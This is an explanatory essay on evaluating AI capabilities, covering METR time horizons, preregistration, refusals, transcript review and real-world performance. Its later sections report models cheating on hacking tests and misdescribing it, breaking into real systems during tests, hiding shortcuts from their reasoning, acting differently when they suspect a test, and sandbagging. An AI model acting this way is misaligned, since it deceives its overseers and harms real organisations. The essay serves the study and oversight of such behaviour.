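*p* = 1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

where *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the human time and *h* is the 50% horizon. The slope, *β*, determines how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the formula gives one half. Setting *p* to 0.8 gives an 80% horizon of *h* × (1/4)^(1/*β*).

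METR accounts for related tasks by dividing each task's weight by the square root of the number of tasks in its family, so a family of sixteen counts as much as four unrelated tasks. It calculates the confidence interval with a bootstrap, repeatedly resampling families, then tasks within them, then attempts at those tasks, and refitting the curve each time.

Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists the estimates that METR's public data file contained in October 2026:

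| Model | 50% horizon (95% interval) | 80% horizon (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 hours (2.7–10.4) | 49 minutes (21–105) |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.9 hours (3.3–13.6) | 66 minutes (32–132) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 hours (5.3–60.6) | 70 minutes (27–170) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.4 hours (3.9–11.6) | 90 minutes (52–159) |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.7 hours (3.1–12.8) | 54 minutes (24–109) |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | 17.4 hours (8.5–55.1) | 3.1 hours (1.6–6.7) |

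Opus 4.6 has almost twice Gemini 3.1 Pro's horizon at 50% but a shorter one at 80%. The intervals are too wide to be sure of either difference, but the 80% column is more relevant to someone who wants work done without checking it.

METR's 20 November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds in its full title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which credits The Information for its figures, reports that newer models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the horizon is doubling every 3.6 months, or about 110 days. Metavert gives METR's earlier estimate as 129 days, with an interval of 104 to 158. The new figure falls within that interval, so it needn't mean that progress has sped up.

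### Why the longest horizons are so uncertain

The fitted curve for Opus 4.6 is shallow, with a slope of about 0.6. It predicts 50% success on a 12-hour task and 40% on a 24-hour one. A ten-point error in the success rate on long tasks could therefore double or halve the horizon, and there are too few long tasks to prevent such an error. According to Metavert, METR's January revision of the suite raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but only five took 16 hours or more. In May, METR warned on its results page that "measurements above 16 hrs are unreliable with our current task suite". Faisal reports that the November suite has longer tasks.

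The estimate also depends on results from short tasks. In its March note, METR altered Opus 4.6's data so that the model passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. This improved the model's record, but its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The model's occasional failures on easy tasks had made the fitted curve slope gently, so it reached 50% at a longer task length. Without those failures the curve dropped more steeply, and the 80% horizon nearly doubled.

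Other reasonable choices matter about as much. Leaving out METR's public tasks reduced the same model's horizon to just over seven hours, almost entirely because this removed a handful of machine-learning research tasks on which the model had done very well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks. Fitting different curves changed the 50% horizon by a factor of about 1.5. METR regards task selection as the biggest source of uncertainty, often a factor of two in each direction. These effects are all in addition to that of the token budget.

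The human times are noisy too. METR estimates that 80% of individual timings fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. The tasks listed as longest probably rank there partly because someone overestimated their length. Correcting for this might reduce the leading models' 50% horizons by around 30%, although METR can't rule out anything from no change to a 60% reduction.

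Correcting for failed attempts has the opposite effect. METR's averages leave out people who tried a task and failed, and those people would presumably have needed longer. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that accounting for these attempts raises the horizons by 28–47%. Because corrections of similar size go in both directions, readers can't apply a simple discount to the published number.

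The doubling time is much steadier, changing by less than 10% in every version of ErnestScribbler's analysis. If every human time were twice as long as it should be, every model's horizon would be too, and the doubling time would stay the same. An error that grows with task length wouldn't cancel out. ErnestScribbler suspects that METR may have given harder tasks to stronger professionals, which could change the trend, but lacks the data to check.

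Models can improve by unequal steps even when the doubling time is steady. Nguyen and Fithian refitted METR's data with a hierarchical model that allowed the relation between human time and difficulty for an AI to be nonlinear. They found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes but rises steadily for shorter and longer tasks. Going from a three-minute horizon to a thirty-minute one was therefore much easier than going from thirty minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Their model also predicted results on held-out tasks better than a linear one. They don't dispute the exponential growth, but their result makes it harder to say how much improvement another doubling represents when the tasks are longer than any in the suite.

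The wide intervals can also make two models look harder to tell apart than they are. Opus 4.5's interval overlaps with Opus 4.6's, but METR calculates each one separately even though both models attempted largely the same tasks. A paired comparison would remove much of the luck, as with the 100 shared tasks. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, takes a sensible approach to such numbers in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, not taking the 12-hour estimate literally but still concluding from it that January's forecasts for software had been much too cautious.

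### Deciding on the analysis beforehand

With this many reasonable choices, an evaluator who has already seen the results can usually find an analysis that gives the answer they want. Suppose two models are equally good, and a company compares them on twenty unrelated benchmarks, each with a 5% chance of showing a difference by luck. The chance of at least one apparent difference is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. If the company publishes only a benchmark that shows a difference, it will wrongly conclude that one model is better, even though its error bars are correct.

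Medicine and psychology deal with this through preregistration, in which researchers record their methods and planned analysis before they collect any data. *PREP-Eval*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, adapts this practice for AI. Evaluators set out their goals, design the evaluation, write a plan, and register all of this before running anything. They can change the plan later, but they have to record and justify the change. Carro and colleagues note that, in recent reports, the largest developers say little about why they chose their benchmarks or whether they ran others that they left out.

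For the company with the fifty flaws, decisions about leaked codes and refused tasks determined whether the model was restricted. A team that made those decisions after seeing the count could have chosen the outcome it wanted. The plan should therefore specify how to handle leaks and refusals, along with the token limits, the number of attempts, which answer counts, and what result would trigger the safeguards.

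The policy should also specify which end of the confidence interval counts. If the policy restricted any model that might plausibly pass half of the tasks, even the count of 23 that the company had before it reran the refused tasks would have led to restrictions, because its interval runs from 32% to 60%. This rule would also restrict some harmless models, and it would restrict more of them with a small test than with a large one, which gives the company a reason to write more tasks.

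Preregistration can't make a poor test valid. Outsiders also need to see the plan and its date, because a private plan won't stop a company from withholding an unwelcome evaluation. Even a rule chosen in advance can still produce an untrustworthy number. METR normally counts an attempt as a failure if the model cheated. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, that rule gave a 50% horizon of 11.3 hours, with an interval from 5 to 40. Excluding the attempts that involved cheating gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400, and counting them as successes gave more than 270. METR published all three figures and said that none was a robust measurement. It judged from other benchmarks and the long-term trend that the model wasn't far beyond its rivals.

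### Whether a ranking is enough

The computer scientist Moritz Hardt, who wrote a book on benchmarks, calls them "the mistake that made machine learning". According to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), he thinks they are fundamentally broken but fixable, and has studied why they drove progress anyway.

One plausible explanation is that researchers mostly needed to know which method was better, and a poor test is often good enough for that. Quanta Magazine's two historical examples are both comparisons. In 1987 a US defence agency's speech benchmark showed that the leading AI systems could not beat much simpler statistical methods, which helped dry up funding for years. In 2012 a neural network beat the other programs at classifying images in the ImageNet benchmark, and the field turned to deep learning. Neither result depended on what a given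 percentage meant outside the test. If a quarter of the answer key is wrong in a way that lowers every model's score by the same amount, all the scores are too low but the ranking is still correct.

That condition doesn't always hold. When Hu and colleagues corrected SciCode's answer keys and tests, one model fell from first to sixth. The order can also depend on the question, as with Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which swap places between 50% and 80% reliability. A ranking also can't show whether a gap is large. A rise from 0% to 2% on a test of breaking into power-grid software might matter more than a rise from 50% to 90% on classroom exercises.

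A buyer choosing between two models at the same price may only need to know how they rank. But a capability threshold concerns what one model can do, and the weakest of ten models may still be above it. A ranking can settle whether a model is below the threshold only through the comparison that the Frontier Model Forum describes, in which the new model scores consistently lower than an older one already judged safe. To show this, the company should run both models on the same tasks and check that the older model scores higher across the whole confidence interval for the difference. On a test of 100 tasks, solving 40 against the older model's 45 wouldn't be enough unless the two models' results differed on very few tasks.

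This will seldom help with a frontier model, which usually outscores its predecessors. When a model outscores them, the company has to find out how much the extra ability matters, which it can't learn from the ranking.

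## Checking for cheating, refusals and recognition of the test

Standard errors and time horizons are calculated as if every pass showed ability and every failure showed a lack of it. In the company's test of fifty software flaws, ten results were not reliable evidence of ability, because four passes relied on a leftover log file and six failures were refusals.

Even with sound tasks and statistics, a run can give misleading results because the environment is broken, or because the model refuses the task, scores by a shortcut, or behaves differently when the run looks like a test.

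| Problem | Usual effect on the score | Signs in the transcript |
|---|---|---|
| Broken environment | Lower if nobody could solve the task, higher if the answer leaks | The same error in every model's attempts, or a pass after almost no work |
| Refusal | Lower | Apologies, policy warnings, long stretches without using a tool |
| Shortcut | Higher | Actions outside the task's scope, or a right answer with no work leading to it |
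| Recognition of the test | Lower, higher or none | Remarks about being evaluated, or nothing at all |

### Counting refusals and tainted passes

In a capability evaluation, a refusal is missing data, because it is evidence of what the model will do rather than what it can do. After the company's team removed the four tainted passes, 23 remained. The model could have been able to pass anywhere from none to all of the six tasks it refused, so the full count could be anywhere from 23 to 29, or 46% to 58%. The company's 50% cut-off falls within that range.

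The tainted passes are also missing data, because a model that read a secret code from a log file might have been able to get it honestly. The team counted these passes as failures. Treating them as unknown raises the top of the range to 33. Rerunning the refused tasks on a version trained not to refuse narrowed the range to between 28 and 32. Deleting the log file and rerunning the other four tasks would resolve the remaining uncertainty.

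Published figures can depend heavily on how testers count refusals. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) covers a test of whether models could escape a simulated sandbox without setting off an alarm. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 refused in 64% of its runs. In the most weakly defended sandbox, it succeeded in 45% of the runs it attempted. If the refusal rate was the same there, it succeeded in about 16% of all runs. The 45% is the better guide to ability, although the runs a model refuses may differ from the ones it attempts.

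Sometimes a refusal comes from a classifier, a separate program that screens what goes into and out of a model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes them as the same model with different safeguards. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) points out that Fable scored 5.1 percentage points lower than Mythos on TerminalBench because safeguards against hacking interfered with unrelated tasks. With the earlier Fable 5, a classifier handed the hardest tasks to a weaker model. A tester who didn't know this might see an ordinary failed attempt in the transcript, with no sign of a refusal. Fable's score is the right one for someone buying Fable, but a safety team needs to know how the model performs without the safeguards.

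### Reading 6,390 transcripts

AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, an October 2025 case study, shows how to check more transcripts than anyone could read. The institute ran nine models from two unnamed developers on 71 hacking tasks, ten times each. This produced 6,390 transcripts, many of them over 10,000 words long. The newest model from each developer solved 55% of the tasks at least once. To find out whether such figures were trustworthy, the team worked in three steps:

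1. Read a sample by hand. The team read failed attempts at ten tasks, looking for bugs and for signs that better elicitation would have helped. Some models refused outright. Others tried for a while and then gave up, including one that announced its defeat in a letter beginning "My dearest friend".
2. Measure every transcript. Software counted the messages, their length and the tools each model used. About 30% of the transcripts from a model labelled B4 were roughly 800 messages long, and 95% of the model's messages in those were apologies for not complying. B4 had been typing its refusals into the tool for submitting answers, which it used 60,000 times in 710 attempts.
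3. Search for particular signs. A keyword search found a stock refusal in 30% of B4's transcripts and 10% of those from another model, B5. It also found a usage-policy warning in 31% of B5's. For vaguer signs, such as giving up, the team had GPT-4.1 read messages and decide whether each contained a given statement. This worked better one message at a time than on whole transcripts.

The second step also revealed problems unrelated to refusals. Three models used a tool in fewer than 75% of their messages, although the scaffold was designed for tool use in every message. Two others hardly used their reasoning mode, even though the team had set it to "high".

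B4's pass rate was a poor measure of its ability because it hadn't engaged with the task in at least 30% of its attempts. AISI didn't fix the faults and rerun the tests, so it is unclear how much any of the scores would have risen.

Checking 90 failed transcripts for one statement cost about £30. At that rate, checking all 6,390 transcripts would cost about £2,100 per statement. The actual cost would probably be lower, because failed attempts tend to be the longest.

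An automatic scanner needs testing too, and AISI only spot-checked this one. Suppose the company's scanner catches 90% of the runs that involve cheating and wrongly flags 2% of the others. If 10 of the company's 250 attempts involve cheating, the scanner will flag about 14, of which nine are real. People can easily read those 14 transcripts, but the other 236 still include one case of cheating. To estimate how much the scanner misses, the team also has to read some unflagged transcripts. If they read 30 at random and find no cheating, up to about 9.5% of the unflagged transcripts could still contain it, by the same arithmetic as for a model that fails thirty times in a row. A joint paper from AISI, NIST (the US standards agency) and other evaluators recommends designing and validating scanners in a repeated cycle.

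### Shortcuts

AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (2026) defines cheating as reaching the goal by a shortcut outside the task's scope or against its rules, whether or not the model intends to deceive. Every model AISI checked tried to cheat in some of the hacking tests without being prompted to, for example by searching the internet for a solution or attacking a computer that wasn't the target. More capable models didn't cheat more often, and AISI suspects that the details of training matter more than ability.

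Cheating inflates a score only if it works and nobody notices. AISI reviews the transcripts behind all its published capability results by hand and says that, to the best of its knowledge, it has missed no successful cheating. It can't be surer because it can't count the cases its reviewers missed. When cheating is common, the score can become almost meaningless even if reviewers catch it, as with METR's time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol. In August 2026, METR found that agents' actions in another company's cyber evaluation seemed aimed mainly at finding out how it was scored.

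Asking a model whether it cheated doesn't work well. In AISI's tests, models that had cheated admitted wrongdoing less than half the time and often described what they did as allowed. Some may have misunderstood the rules. Clear rules in the task instructions would at least make misunderstanding a less plausible explanation and help reviewers agree on what counts as cheating.

### Tests that reached real people

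Faulty test environments can cause security problems as well as spoil scores. In 2026, AISI set up a hacking task wrongly, making it impossible to solve. The model kept looking for a way to cheat and ended up trying to reach the institute's own evaluation systems from outside, which set off a security alert but did no damage.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during tests built by the same partner. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet.

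Anthropic found three of the cases by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. The fourth was in a set that the company had failed to include, so even a perfect scanner would have missed it. Staff found it only when they were collecting transcripts to share with METR. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A simple first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed those, finding the same four cases and nothing else as serious.

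In July, AISI had its own incident, this time with internet access deliberately switched on. In nine of 43 runs, Claude Mythos 5 took actions outside its task that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In one run, it proposed a malicious change to a real open-source project. AISI stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert.

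Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the test in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model wrote that it believed everything was simulated.

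AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests. By October it had added tighter internet controls and real-time monitoring and could resume most of its work, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). AISI had allowed internet access because real attackers have it, so tests that restrict it may underestimate what attackers could do with the model.

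### What written reasoning leaves out

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, so a reviewer would naturally look there for signs of cheating, but this can go badly wrong. Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning.

*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes figures on shortcuts from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Over the course of training, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

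If those signs are a fair measure of how many shortcuts the model took, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start, there were 126 by the end. Shortcuts the model didn't mention rose from about 11 to 46, while those it did mention fell only from 89 to 80. A monitor that counted suspicious words would have shown a large improvement while the problem was getting worse.

This was a small run and not part of any released model. In a comparable run without the penalty on reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the start, so the penalty probably caused the change. Google cites the episode as an example of why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

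A model's reasoning can also leave out cheating when, as far as outsiders know, nobody has made this mistake. In AISI's hacking tests, models often didn't mention the cheating in their reasoning. Claude Opus 4.7, which sets the length of its own reasoning, rarely wrote any for the cheating action. Other models reasoned about whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway.

One reason to trust a model's written reasoning is that the model can't do hard enough tasks without it, so it must contain the relevant information. *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, by Google DeepMind's safety researchers, cautions that people may still be unable to understand it. The argument also covers fewer tasks than it used to. 凤凰网 reports from AISI's December study that GPT-6 Astra can solve mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing down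 any working. For the models AISI had tested before, the figure was at most about 6 minutes.

If a model writes that it plans to cheat, that is good evidence of cheating, but finding no such statement is weak evidence that the model was honest. Reviewers do better to start with the commands the model ran and the output it got back.

### What recognition of the test changes

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is, or may be, in a test. In one of AISI's pre-release tests, Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of runs that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developer intends. 凤凰网 reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it.

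This is a serious problem for tests of behaviour, because a model that suspects it is being tested may behave better than it would with a customer. Anthropic has tried to measure how often that suspicion affects what a model does, using tools that examine the model's internal states as well as its words. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that in Anthropic's own behaviour audits, awareness of the test shaped a substantive choice by Mythos 5.2 in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three other recent Claude models. The 43% doesn't conflict with AISI's 96%, because models consider that something might be a test much more often than they act on it.

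Anthropic acknowledges that awareness of being tested affects its confidence in the model's safety. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, had already listed as a limitation that awareness might be more common than the company believed. But cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how awareness changes the model's behaviour, or even in which direction. Without such an estimate, readers can't tell how much to discount the reassuring results.

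One way to estimate the effect is to tell the model that it is being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) took a task with a tempting shortcut and added a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. The experiment covered one task and took a couple of days, and peralice calls the results very tentative. If Fable 5.2 already suspected a test in some of the runs without the line, the true effect of awareness is larger than the measured difference.

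Awareness of being tested matters for a capability test only if it changes how the model approaches the task, especially how hard it tries. A challenge to find a secret code on a practice network is obviously a test, and a model that knows this and does its best gets an accurate score. AISI's 96% comes from an alignment evaluation, so it is not by itself a reason to think that Mythos 5.2's hacking or biology scores are too low. A model's score would be too low if it held back, and too high if it worked harder for examiners than for customers. If it cheated less because it suspected a test, its score would be lower but more accurate.

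The company could check this by running the same tasks with and without obvious signs of a test, then comparing pass rates, tokens used and how often the model gives up. With only 100 tasks, though, a difference of five points could easily be luck.

### Sandbagging

Sandbagging is deliberate underperformance on a test. In December 2025, the UK government's announcement *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* said that no model in AISI's tests had shown harmful or spontaneous behaviour. That changed with the incidents of 2026, but in those cases the models were trying too hard to complete their tasks. The models that AISI and METR caught cheating were also trying to score higher. These cases are weak evidence about sandbagging, because a model that cheats to pass a programming task could still deliberately underperform on a question about pathogens.

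Researchers have seen models deliberately underperform in experiments, but it is much harder to tell whether a released model does so unprompted. In its August report, Anthropic judges that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, but lists the possibility that they do among the report's limitations. Google's October report includes a section on awareness and deliberate underperformance in its assessment of chemical and biological risks.

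The best test of detection so far is the auditing game by Taylor, Black and colleagues, which AISI published in December 2025. It covered ten detection methods and also tested ways of recovering hidden abilities. One team trained some models to underperform, and a second team tried to identify them but couldn't do so reliably. Improvement after fine-tuning didn't prove that a model had been underperforming, because some models that weren't hiding anything also improved.

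The game may not be a good guide to sandbagging that models develop on their own. According to *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of December 2025*, such models could be harder to detect than those in the game, while models that reason openly about their strategy could be easier to detect.

A company can still look for suspicious patterns, such as a model that finds a certain kind of bug in ordinary programs but misses it when the task calls it a security flaw. Someone should read those transcripts, because the cause may be a quiet refusal or a badly worded task rather than sandbagging. A model that underperformed equally on both versions would pass this check, so the company would still need to try fine-tuning when a model scores low on a dangerous task.

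## Comparing test scores with performance on real work

Even when a test has a sound answer key, good elicitation and no cheating, a buyer may still not know how the model will perform at work, because the buyer's tasks were not written for a test. A safety team has the same difficulty when it uses results from practice networks to judge what an intruder could do to a real network.

Suppose a small firm wants an AI agent to fix its billing program. In a benchmark such as SWE-bench Verified, the agent would start from a written bug report, and hidden tests would check its fix. At the firm, the agent would start from a customer's email saying that an invoice "looks off".

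### Why real work differs from a test

The agent first has to find out what "off" means. It may not have been told that the firm rounds some amounts under an old agreement with this customer. A colleague would know this or know whom to ask. Benchmark tasks can also lack context. OpenAI traces some of the faults in SWE-bench Pro to how open-source projects work, since a bug report is often one part of a long discussion and doesn't describe the whole task.

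Feedback is also weaker at the firm. If the agent's repair crashes the program, the agent can see the error and try again, but if the repair makes every invoice a few cents too low, people may not notice until the end of the quarter. The repair could also be correct but too convoluted for anyone else to maintain, which the hidden tests would not detect.

Rare errors can matter more than all of this. Suppose each job the agent does saves $100 of a programmer's time, but one job in 200 goes wrong in a way that costs $30,000. Errors then cost an average of $150 per job, so the firm loses $50 per job on an agent that is right 99.5% of the time. A pass-or-fail benchmark doesn't measure how much errors cost, because it scores a misplaced comma and a deleted customer database both as zero.

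Other differences favour the agent in real work. Most tests don't let it ask questions, whereas a programmer at the firm can read its first attempt, explain what is wrong and let it try again. The firm can also give it better tools, notes from earlier jobs and a larger token budget. A test score can therefore overestimate or underestimate how well the agent will do at the firm, and finding out which requires measuring its real work.

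### What maintainers thought of code that passed its tests

METR has measured one of these differences, between code that passes automatic tests and code that people are willing to use. In an open-source project, the maintainers decide whether to merge a proposed change, or patch, into the official version.

METR (2025) tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 tasks from two large projects. Each task had taken human maintainers between 20 minutes and four hours. The model's patches passed all the tests 38% of the time, plus or minus 19 points. METR's staff read 15 of the patches, four of which had passed, and judged that none was ready to merge. All four passing patches lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and one got the core function wrong. But four patches is a small sample, and even if maintainers would accept half of all passing patches, they would reject all four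 about 6% of the time.

The patches could still have been useful. METR estimated that a person would need 42 minutes on average to make one ready, while the original work took 1.3 hours, so the agent would have saved roughly half an hour per task even though none of its patches were acceptable. METR calls the repair times very rough, and its staff could compare the patches with the human solution. A maintainer without that solution would also have to find out what was wrong.

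For a larger study, METR (2026) recruited four active maintainers from three of the twelve projects in SWE-bench Verified. They reviewed 296 patches that five models had written for 95 of the benchmark's problems. Of these patches, 265 had passed the tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human-written patches, and they weren't told whether a person or a model had written each patch. The projects had merged all 47 human-written patches, but the maintainers accepted only 68% of them. To adjust for this strictness, METR divided the models' acceptance rates by 0.68, so a rate of 34% became 50%.

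After this adjustment, the models' acceptance rate averaged 24.2 percentage points below their test score (standard error 2.7), compared with 34.9 points without it. These gaps imply that the models passed the tests on about 58% of problems, and that maintainers would have merged their patches for about 23%, or 33% after the adjustment. METR concludes that maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the passing patches.

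The standard error understates the uncertainty in the gap because it treats the 68% as exact. With only 47 human repairs, the 95% interval for that figure runs from about 55% to 81%. Replacing 68% with each end of the interval gives gaps of about 16 and 30 points. The maintainers may also have recognised some of the human repairs, in which case 68% is too high and the adjusted gap too large. Even so, some gap seems likely.

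METR also assumed that maintainers would reject any patch that failed the tests. It checked 31 such patches, covering 27 problems, and found that the tests had wrongly rejected a patch for only one problem. OpenAI's audit of the same benchmark found many more tests that reject good work, but the audit covered only problems that OpenAI's o3 model had trouble solving.

The reasons for rejection ranged from poor style to a failure to fix the bug. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 had nearly equal test scores, passing the tests on 61 and 60 problems respectively, but METR found GPT-5 substantially weaker on code quality.

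Subtracting 24 points from a current model's score would be a mistake. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, and each model had one attempt with no chance to respond to comments. METR thinks better prompting would probably fix many of the problems with style and project rules. Both projects in the first study also had unusually strict standards, and the billing firm might accept code that they would send back.

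### Research tasks at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, reports newer figures for tasks that the company's researchers gave to coding agents. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), the agents completed an estimated 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks without human intervention in October, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. These task lengths are estimates of how long a person would have needed.

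These figures can be roughly converted to METR's time horizons, the length of task that agents complete half the time. If typical tasks in the two bands take 2.8 and 5.7 hours (the geometric midpoints), drawing METR's curve through each month's two success rates gives a horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2 hours 15 minutes in October, which is a doubling every five months. On METR's own tasks, the newest models have a horizon of about a work week, and horizons double roughly every four months.

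By this calculation, the horizon on OpenAI's real tasks is more than ten times shorter than on METR's tests, but it is growing almost as fast. The calculation is crude because the curve is determined by only two success rates, which leaves no data to test its fit, and the March result lies outside the range of the data. The two horizons are also measured differently. OpenAI counts a task as failed if anyone has to step in, and a researcher who knows the code works faster than a newcomer hired for a test, so a three-hour task at OpenAI may well be harder than a three-hour task at METR. These differences probably explain some of the gap.

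OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed which tasks they give agents. This could matter a lot because success varied widely by type of task. From 1 August to 18 October, agents succeeded without help 79% of the time when monitoring training runs for problems, but 25% of the time when writing code for inference and serving, the software that runs a finished model for its users. If a team's requests were half monitoring and half serving code, the overall rate would be 52%. If the team learned from experience and made three-quarters of its requests monitoring, the rate would rise to about 66% without any improvement in the agents.

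The unaided rate also leaves out useful work. In OpenAI's data from earlier in the year, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one human intervention, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. A researcher who spends ten minutes correcting an agent and saves five hours has little reason to care that the task counts as a failure of autonomy. (Whether people really do save time is a question for trials that compare work with and without AI.)

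OpenAI's researchers appear to value the agents. In a survey, the median researcher said they would give up 30% of the team's computing or 40% of its staff to keep them. This isn't strong evidence, because the question was hypothetical and the respondents work for the company that makes the agents, but it is consistent with the agents being much more valuable than one would expect from their unaided success rate.

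### Stronger models and larger budgets than outsiders have

OpenAI's researchers may also get more from AI than outside tests suggest, because companies use models internally before releasing them, if they release them at all, and can run them on far more computing than most testers can afford. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who puts the difference in computing at something like 10,000 times. That is a loose figure from a social media post, but larger budgets do raise scores on many tasks, and a company with thousands of chips can run many agents at once.

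Public scores can therefore understate what AI is doing inside a developer, even if they are accurate for the public models. They can also overstate what customers get, because the customers' version may have a smaller budget or stricter safeguards than the one in the announcement. Anyone comparing a score with real use first has to check that both involve the same model and roughly the same set-up.

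### Claude Mythos on benchmarks and in the field

Hacking is useful for this comparison because people can count the flaws a model finds in real software. In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations and described it as a leap in both finding and exploiting software flaws. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) examined the two abilities separately.

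To measure exploitation, Epoch AI combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks into one index. Such an index assigns each model an ability and each benchmark a difficulty, using the values that best reproduce all the scores, so that models that took different tests can be compared on a single scale. Epoch AI also corrected for impossible tasks. On ExploitGym, for example, only about 65% of the 898 flaws seem to be exploitable in the required way, so a model that exploits 300 of them gets 51% instead of 33%.

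Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of three to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of one to five months. Harder tests revealed this difference. Some people had earlier concluded that the two models were equal because they had used an early version of Mythos Preview or tests that both models had nearly saturated.

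Epoch AI found no unsaturated benchmark for discovering flaws, so it turned to field data. At 21 notable organisations that used Mythos Preview, the number of serious flaws on public record was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. The increase is weaker evidence of a leap in ability than it looks, because Anthropic was also providing up to $100 million in credits for the search. With that much more searching, an older model might have found many of the same flaws.

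The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had already checked its code with several AI tools. Mythos Preview then found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms, and the lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than the earlier tools. Epoch AI takes this as a sign that earlier AI was already very good at finding flaws. The result is limited evidence about Mythos, though, because even a much better tool can't find many flaws in code that has few left.

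Finding more flaws may not make anyone much safer. *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (Insurance Journal, 2026) quotes an unnamed researcher with early access to Mythos who, for months if not years, had been finding more bugs with AI than anyone could handle. The hard part was confirming, ranking and fixing them without breaking anything. Epoch AI thinks Mythos Preview's practical advantage probably lies in this later work, because a model that can build a working exploit can show that a flaw is real. Curl's maintainers considered the number of false alarms low, even at four for one real flaw.

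Wiblin, in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, objects that the less impressive benchmarks don't cover what worried people most, the discovery of serious unknown flaws in important software. He adds that a steady trend in scores can hide a jump in practical impact. For example, if an attack needs ten steps in a row, raising a model's success rate at each step from 90% to 97% raises its chance of completing the attack from 35% to 74%.

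On the other hand, existing scores may overstate how well a model would do against a well-defended company. AISI says its tests show that Mythos Preview can exploit weakly secured systems, and it plans to add practice networks with active monitoring and responses to incidents like those of real staff. Still, the accidental break-ins of 2026 show that Claude models can get into some real organisations' systems. They don't show how often an attempt would succeed.

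### Whether benchmarks track progress on open-ended work

The best argument for benchmarks is that scores on different tests tend to rise together. Epoch AI's index combines results from hacking tests by AISI, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and others into one number per model, and these numbers show a fairly steady trend. If developers were only teaching their models to pass particular tests, we could infer little from a gain on one about performance on another. Performance on real work has improved too. In METR's maintainer study, the oldest model solved 30 of 95 problems according to the tests and the newest solved 63, and the share of patches that maintainers would merge also rose.

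METR used an index of this kind when it studied whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's staff spent eleven weeks on the study, interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data. On Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's general index, scores since October 2025 had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

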